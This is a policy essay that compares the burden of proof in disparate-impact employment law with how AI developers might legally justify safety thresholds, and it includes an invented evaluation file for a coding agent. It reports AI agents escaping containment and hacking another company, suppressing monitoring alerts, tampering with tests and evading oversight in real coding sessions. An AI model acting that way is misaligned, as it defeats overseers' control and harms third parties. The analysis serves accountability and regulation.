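*Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) concerned a state agency that required candidates for promotion to pass a written test before it considered them further. The agency then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones:

| | Black candidates | White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 |
| Passed | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) |
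| Won promotion | 11 (23%) | 35 (14%) |

The test's impact ratio was 0.68, but across the whole process Black candidates were promoted at 1.7 times the rate of white candidates. The state argued that this overall result, the "bottom line", was a complete defence. The Supreme Court disagreed, five to four, because Title VII protects individuals, and the 22 Black candidates who failed the test gained nothing from the promotion of 11 others. The state therefore had to justify the test itself.

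Section 4(C) of the Guidelines is more lenient. If a whole selection process has no adverse impact, the agencies usually won't examine its separate stages. But this only describes how the agencies use their discretion, and after *Teal* it doesn't protect an employer from a lawsuit by people who failed a stage.

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) restricts what an employer can do after seeing test results. In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took promotion exams. On the exam for lieutenants, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of Black candidates and 20% of Hispanic candidates. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit and threw out the results. Firefighters who had done well then sued for intentional discrimination and won in the Supreme Court by five votes to four.

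The Court held that an employer may discard exam results because of race only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. The gap in pass rates was large enough to begin such a case against New Haven, but it didn't show that the city would lose. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams weren't job related, or that it had refused an equally good alternative with less impact. An employer has more freedom before it gives an exam, when it can still change the design to make it fairer.

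### The Justice Department's reversal in 2026

On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the executive branch, rejected much of this framework. Its *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the Uniform Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional.

The Office argues that if unequal results expose an employer to lawsuits, the employer has a reason to adjust its hiring by race to make the results more equal, as New Haven did. It also argues that the government can't pressure employers to discriminate by race, because the Constitution forbids the government to do so itself. To avoid a conflict with the Constitution, the Office reads Title VII's disparate-impact rules as only a way to detect probable intentional discrimination.

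On this reading, an employer only has to show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks are presumed to be job related. Applicants have to prove that the practice itself caused the gap, and that an alternative would work equally well for the employer, including on cost. Chicago could probably have defended its cut score of 89 just by saying it wanted a manageable number of candidates.

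The Office also calls the Guidelines' demands on validation studies excessive, counting 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 25 for a construct study and 19 for a content study. That criticism has some merit, and in 1980 the *Guardians* court refused to make employers follow the Guidelines in every detail. But the court still asked employers to show, in a simpler way, that the test and its passing score suited the job, whereas the Office would presume that the test does.

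The Department of Justice had once taken the other side, suing SEPTA in 1997 over the fitness test. When SEPTA later asked the Supreme Court to review the 1999 ruling, the department opposed the request in its *Brief for the United States in Opposition*.

Other agencies soon acted on the opinion. On 31 July OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations but kept the requirement that hiring practices be job related and based on sound job analysis. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC planned to issue a final rescission in November, effective January 2027. By October the agency had sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

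### The case against the new reading

The opinion guides the executive branch, but it doesn't bind the courts or change the statute. The National Law Review article, written for employers, notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims. *Griggs*, *Albemarle* and *Teal* remain Supreme Court precedents.

The opinion is difficult to reconcile with the statute. Congress gave employers the burden of persuasion in 1991, and a presumption that tests are job related shifts much of it back to applicants. Even if Congress overrode *Wards Cove* only on that burden, as the Office says, *Wards Cove* still required a practice to serve the employer's goals "in a significant way" and ruled out insubstantial justifications. A practice that is merely "convenient" might not have met the standard that prompted Congress to act.

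The wording of the 1991 Act gives some support to a looser standard. Judge Weis pointed out that a vetoed 1990 bill had said "required by business necessity", while the Act says "consistent with". The Third Circuit relied instead on the one official memorandum that Congress allowed courts to consult, which refers them to *Griggs* and the other decisions before *Wards Cove*.

*Griggs* is a further problem for the Office's new reading, because Duke Power lost even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Office replies that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. Those facts make the outcome easier to reconcile with the new reading, but the Court said Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices, "not simply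 the motivation".

The constitutional question is still open. The Supreme Court declined to decide it in *Ricci*, and in a 2015 housing case it warned that liability based only on a statistical gap could raise serious constitutional questions. But the three steps already require more than a gap, because an employer with good evidence for its test can keep using the test.

Civil rights lawyers can point to SEPTA's running test as an example of what a presumption of job relatedness would protect. The Public Interest Law Center's *Employment Discrimination at SEPTA* says that the test was stricter than that of any other municipal or transit police force in the country, though this is one side's account, since the Center represented the women in the case. The Third Circuit worried in 1999 that job requirements can reflect old prejudices instead of real needs, and a court that presumes a requirement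 is job related is less likely to discover when that has happened.

Psychologists object to letting a presumption take the place of a study. The Guidelines drew on testing standards prepared by the American Psychological Association and two educational bodies, and those standards don't depend on the EEOC. Research on hiring also gives little reason to assume that a test works, since even structured interviews vary widely in validity between settings.

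Withdrawing the Guidelines could also hurt employers, because they would lose an officially approved way to defend a test. Judges may go on using the same principles, so the National Law Review article advises employers to keep their validation records. The EEOC has also proposed to drop the requirement to keep records of selection by race, sex and ethnicity. Applicants need figures like these to prove disparate impact, the first step in a case, so many cases would fail without them.

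### The same limit under four rules

SEPTA's 12-minute limit shows how much depends on the burden of proof. Here is how the evidence from the 1998 trial would probably fare under each rule:

| Rule | What someone has to prove | Result for the 12-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| *Wards Cove* (1989) | Applicants: it does not significantly serve a legitimate goal | Probably stands |
| *Spurlock* (1972) | SEPTA, with a lighter burden: it is job related | Probably stands |
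| *Lanning* (1999) | SEPTA: it measures the minimum the job requires | Falls without better evidence |
| Justice Department (2026) | SEPTA: it is rational or helpful | Almost certainly stands |

The runners, arrests and pass rates are the same in every row. Only the 1999 rule gave SEPTA a reason to find out how people who failed the run would perform on the job. The resulting studies had flaws, but they were better evidence than SEPTA had offered before.

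A limit on cheating by an AI model would work the same way. As with a non-inferiority test, the developer has a good reason to collect more data only if it must prove that the model meets the limit.

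## How an AI developer could defend a threshold in law

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether an AI developer set a safety threshold at the right level. A developer has to use new statutes, pending lawsuits and the general law of negligence to predict what a judge would want.

California filed the closest case so far on 16 November 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued its experiments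 despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models. OpenAI replies that the suit seems to single it out over a challenge that every major lab has identified. The dispute is about containment during testing, not a limit for release, but it may show how much a company's own rules can count against it in court.

### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, places its main duties on companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), each company must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how the company defines thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50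 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control.

The legislature therefore fixed the size of the harm but left each company to decide what probability of that harm is acceptable. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish a justification within 30 days. The law does not require companies to justify their original thresholds, so a company has to give reasons for loosening a strict threshold but not for starting with a lax one.

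A limit on everyday cheating would usually fall outside these required thresholds. If a developer included one in its framework, it could face a penalty for exceeding that limit. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company with these duties, and only the Attorney General can sue. The risk still gives the company's lawyers a reason to leave out a number that the law doesn't require.

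The law can also miss serious failures. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that it didn't cover the OpenAI attack on Hugging Face. For example, developers must report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, but this attack was a break-in to computer servers.

Supporters and critics of SB 53 disagree about whether anyone can check compliance. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and the government verifies what they say about it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law's text mostly supports the critics. Developers must send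 the state summaries of some risk assessments, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but nobody has to audit their thresholds.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which gave the Act its present form, requires companies to describe their thresholds "in detail" and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Companies have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has enacted a similar law.

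### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic", or large-scale, risks. A voluntary Code of Practice gives them one way to comply. According to Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the Code must describe and justify their criteria for accepting a risk. The criteria include risk tiers, or levels of increasing danger, and the company must say what safeguards it would need at each tier. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises Measure 4.1 of the Code as requiring "clear and measurable thresholds" for each risk. If a risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again.

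Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin to allow for uncertainty in the assessment. A developer could calculate the margin from the errors in past forecasts, such as OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4.

The Code is the closest of these regimes to hiring law, because a signatory has to justify both where it sets a threshold and any change to it. But the Code sets no acceptable rate of misbehaviour, and ordinary cheating may not count as a systemic risk. The Act separately requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standard or case law that explains what level that is.

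The European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the EU market, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Source of law | Who sets the threshold | Must the developer justify it? | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer | Only when changing it | $1 million per violation |
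| RAISE Act | The developer | Only when changing it | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, for signatories of the Code | The developer | Yes | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Negligence | A judge or jury, after the harm | In practice, yes | Damages |

### Proposals in Congress

Three federal proposals would go further: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. None was law as of early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

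An approval rule would put the burden of proof on the developer before release, as a non-inferiority test does. A liability rule would let the developer choose the threshold but make it pay for more of the harm. Under strict liability, which applies without proof of carelessness, even a well-documented threshold might not be a defence.

### Would a reasonable developer have released the model?

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. The injured person generally has to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused their loss. For a release decision, the main question is whether a reasonable developer would have released a model that showed the behaviour at this rate, given the likely harm and the burden of preventing it.

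Judge Learned Hand put the comparison into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. A defendant is negligent if:

*cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm*

Suppose a coding agent will do 10 million tasks before it is replaced. The developer thinks it will cheat in 1% of them but sees a 10% chance that the true rate is 4%. One cheat in 1,000 costs somebody $5,000, so the higher rate would mean 300,000 more cheats and $1.5 million more harm. A test that would reveal the higher rate costs $50,000, and the repairs would then cost $400,000. The test has a 10% chance of saving $1.1 million, for an expected saving of $110,000 before the price of the test. A developer that skipped it would look careless. If the test cost $200,000, skipping it would be easier to defend.

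Juries seldom do this arithmetic, and the parties would dispute the inputs. But the formula includes everyone's losses, so a developer can't justify a release by counting only its own.

A developer could also argue that its threshold matched its competitors', which would help but wouldn't settle the matter. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held the owner of two tugboats liable for going to sea without working radios, even though most tugs had none, because a whole industry can lag behind reasonable care. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the EU's Code may indicate the norms that will shape expectations elsewhere. If so, an American plaintiff could cite the Code against a developer that never signed it.

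Complying with SB 53 or the RAISE Act isn't a complete defence either, because both preserve duties under other laws. California's complaint against OpenAI, for instance, relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

Many people harmed by cheating might still be unable to sue for negligence. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, and a customer's contract may limit what the developer owes. If an agent deleted a bystander's files, the bystander would have to persuade the court that lost data counts as property damage.

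### A written threshold as evidence

Setting a threshold before testing helps a developer show that it considered the risk and didn't choose the threshold to fit the result. It can also help the company defend its public statements. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith, and dated records are the obvious way to prove both.

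The same records can hurt the developer if it misses its threshold and releases the model anyway. Suppose it set a limit of 1%, measured 3% and went ahead because a competitor was about to launch. A plaintiff could then use the records to show that the developer knew about the danger, rather than having to argue that it should have known. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear collision. Ford's own crash tests had shown the weakness, and fixing it would have cost a few dollars per car.

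Courts usually treat a company's internal rules as evidence of reasonable care, not as the legal standard. If the rules were the standard, a developer with a 1% limit would violate it when its model scored 3%, while a developer with a 5% limit would not. Under the usual approach, the stricter developer can still argue that 3% was reasonable, but it has to explain why it set a lower limit.

### A defence file for a 1% limit

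The Uniform Guidelines list what an employer should record about a validation study, and their headings suit an AI evaluation even if the agencies withdraw the Guidelines. Here is a file for an invented coding agent with a 1% limit on cheating:

| Heading | Entry | Could a developer fill it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide whether to release an agent that can edit shared files | Yes |
| Behaviour defined | Tampering with a test, breaking a stated limit, or meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose | Yes |
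| Criterion | Share of real sessions with the same behaviour in the first three months | Partly |
| Sample | 200 scenarios based on real tasks, with 25 runs of each | Yes, at some cost |
| Results | Cheating in 20 of 5,000 runs (0.4%) on the first attempt, with an interval of 0.2% to 0.9% | Yes |
| Reason for the cutoff | A 1% limit costs less overall than 2% or 0.5% | Only with rough estimates |
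| Alternatives considered | Other limits, compulsory backups, release to fewer users | Yes |

The interval assumes a correlation of 0.1 between runs of the same scenario, which makes the 5,000 runs equivalent to about 1,470 independent ones. Under the same assumption, Gray Swan's 25 scenarios couldn't show that a model meets a 1% limit, because even a model that never cheated in them would have an upper bound of 1.2%.

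The criterion is harder to fill in. Transluce found severe cases of evading oversight in about 2% of real coding sessions, but it used a different definition and a different model from this developer's. OpenAI's forecasting study compared simulated behaviour with real use but didn't include the company's coding agent. The developer would therefore have to track its own earlier agents in real use, and describe the new agent's entry as a forecast until it had data from real sessions.

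The reason for the cutoff is the weakest entry. Suppose earlier agents cheated in real use at 0.3 times their rate in testing, and the new agent will do a million tasks a day. At the 1% limit, it would cheat 3,000 times a day. If one cheat in 1,000 costs somebody $5,000, the harm is $15,000 a day. The developer can then compare limits (all these figures are invented):

| Change in the limit | Harm avoided in a year | Cost of more training and delay |
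|---|---|---|
| From 2% to 1% | $5.5 million | $3 million |
| From 1% to 0.5% | $2.7 million | $5 million |

On these figures, it is worth the cost to tighten the limit to 1% but not to 0.5%. This is a better reason for a 1% limit than "our competitors use 1%", but it depends on the estimate that one cheat in 1,000 does damage. If the true share were one in 400, a 0.5% limit would also be worth the cost. Someone outside the company should check the one-in-1,000 estimate first.

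Most companies would start with much less than this, judging by the policies that Stelling and colleagues graded. Anterola and colleagues describe companies' thresholds as ad hoc, with limited justification. A developer can adapt METR's (2025) example framework, which is based mainly on the EU's Code and includes a section on deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It should also keep the raw results, since the Code's signatories must retain detailed safety records for at least ten years, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

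An opponent would look first at the alternatives, as in a hiring case. A plaintiff in a negligence case would point to a cheap precaution the developer rejected, such as backing up files before the agent edits them. The developer should therefore document the cost of each alternative and the reason for rejecting it.

### Changing the threshold after the result

Suppose the model had cheated in 40 runs instead of 20. Its measured rate would be 0.8%, but the interval would reach 1.4%, so the model would fail the 1% limit. Suppose the developer then raised the limit to 1.5% and released the model.

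If the limit was part of its SB 53 framework, the developer would have to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change, so users could have the model before they saw the reasons. Signatories of the EU's Code must keep a changelog of how, why and when they updated their framework, but neither requirement prevents a developer from changing the limit.

Raising the limit would be defensible if the reason didn't depend on this model's score. For example, new data might show that earlier agents cheated in real use at 0.2 times their rate in testing, not 0.3 times as the developer had assumed. If the developer still accepted a cheating rate of 0.3% in real use, the limit in testing would rise from 1% (0.3% divided by 0.3) to 1.5% (0.3% divided by 0.2). The developer should have an outsider check the data, and then apply the new limit to any earlier model that failed the old one.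 New Haven needed a "strong basis in evidence" to discard its exam results. AI law has no such rule, but a jury would probably be just as suspicious of a limit that moved a week before launch.

Tightening a limit after an accident carries less legal risk for a developer. Federal and California courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later safety improvement to prove earlier negligence, because allowing that evidence would discourage improvements. This rule wouldn't protect a developer that loosened its limit before the accident.

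### Reasons, paperwork and candour

Borrowing this kind of file from employment law would help because a developer would have to state its reasons while they could still affect the decision. SEPTA, by contrast, produced its best evidence only after a court demanded it. A board or regulator would also learn more from a blank entry for the criterion than from a confident summary.

Opponents can point to the same case, because some of SEPTA's research looked like an attempt to defend a cutoff it had already chosen. An AI developer could fill in all seven headings for the same purpose. The Justice Department's complaint about the Guidelines' documentation demands would also apply, particularly for small companies. The American Enterprise Institute report argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A short file with the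 raw results attached would avoid much of this paperwork, and reviewers should spend most of their time on the criterion and the reason for the cutoff.

The more serious objection is that keeping careful records may deter candid testing. A developer that looks hard for cheating and records a rate of 4% has created evidence against itself. This worry seems realistic given the OpenAI lawsuit. Boone reports that Bonta's complaint cites the company's own disclosure that agents working inside OpenAI had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding information, so disclosing less might not have protected it.

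Existing rules offer developers some reassurance. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the EU's Code says that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. Neither rule stops an injured person's lawyer from demanding test results in court. Negligence law limits the benefit of not testing, because a developer is responsible for dangers it should have discovered. But proving what a company should have discovered is much harder than showing a jury its test results, so a developer that tests less may still have a legal advantage. Legislators could reduce that advantage by requiring every large developer to run and record the same basic tests.
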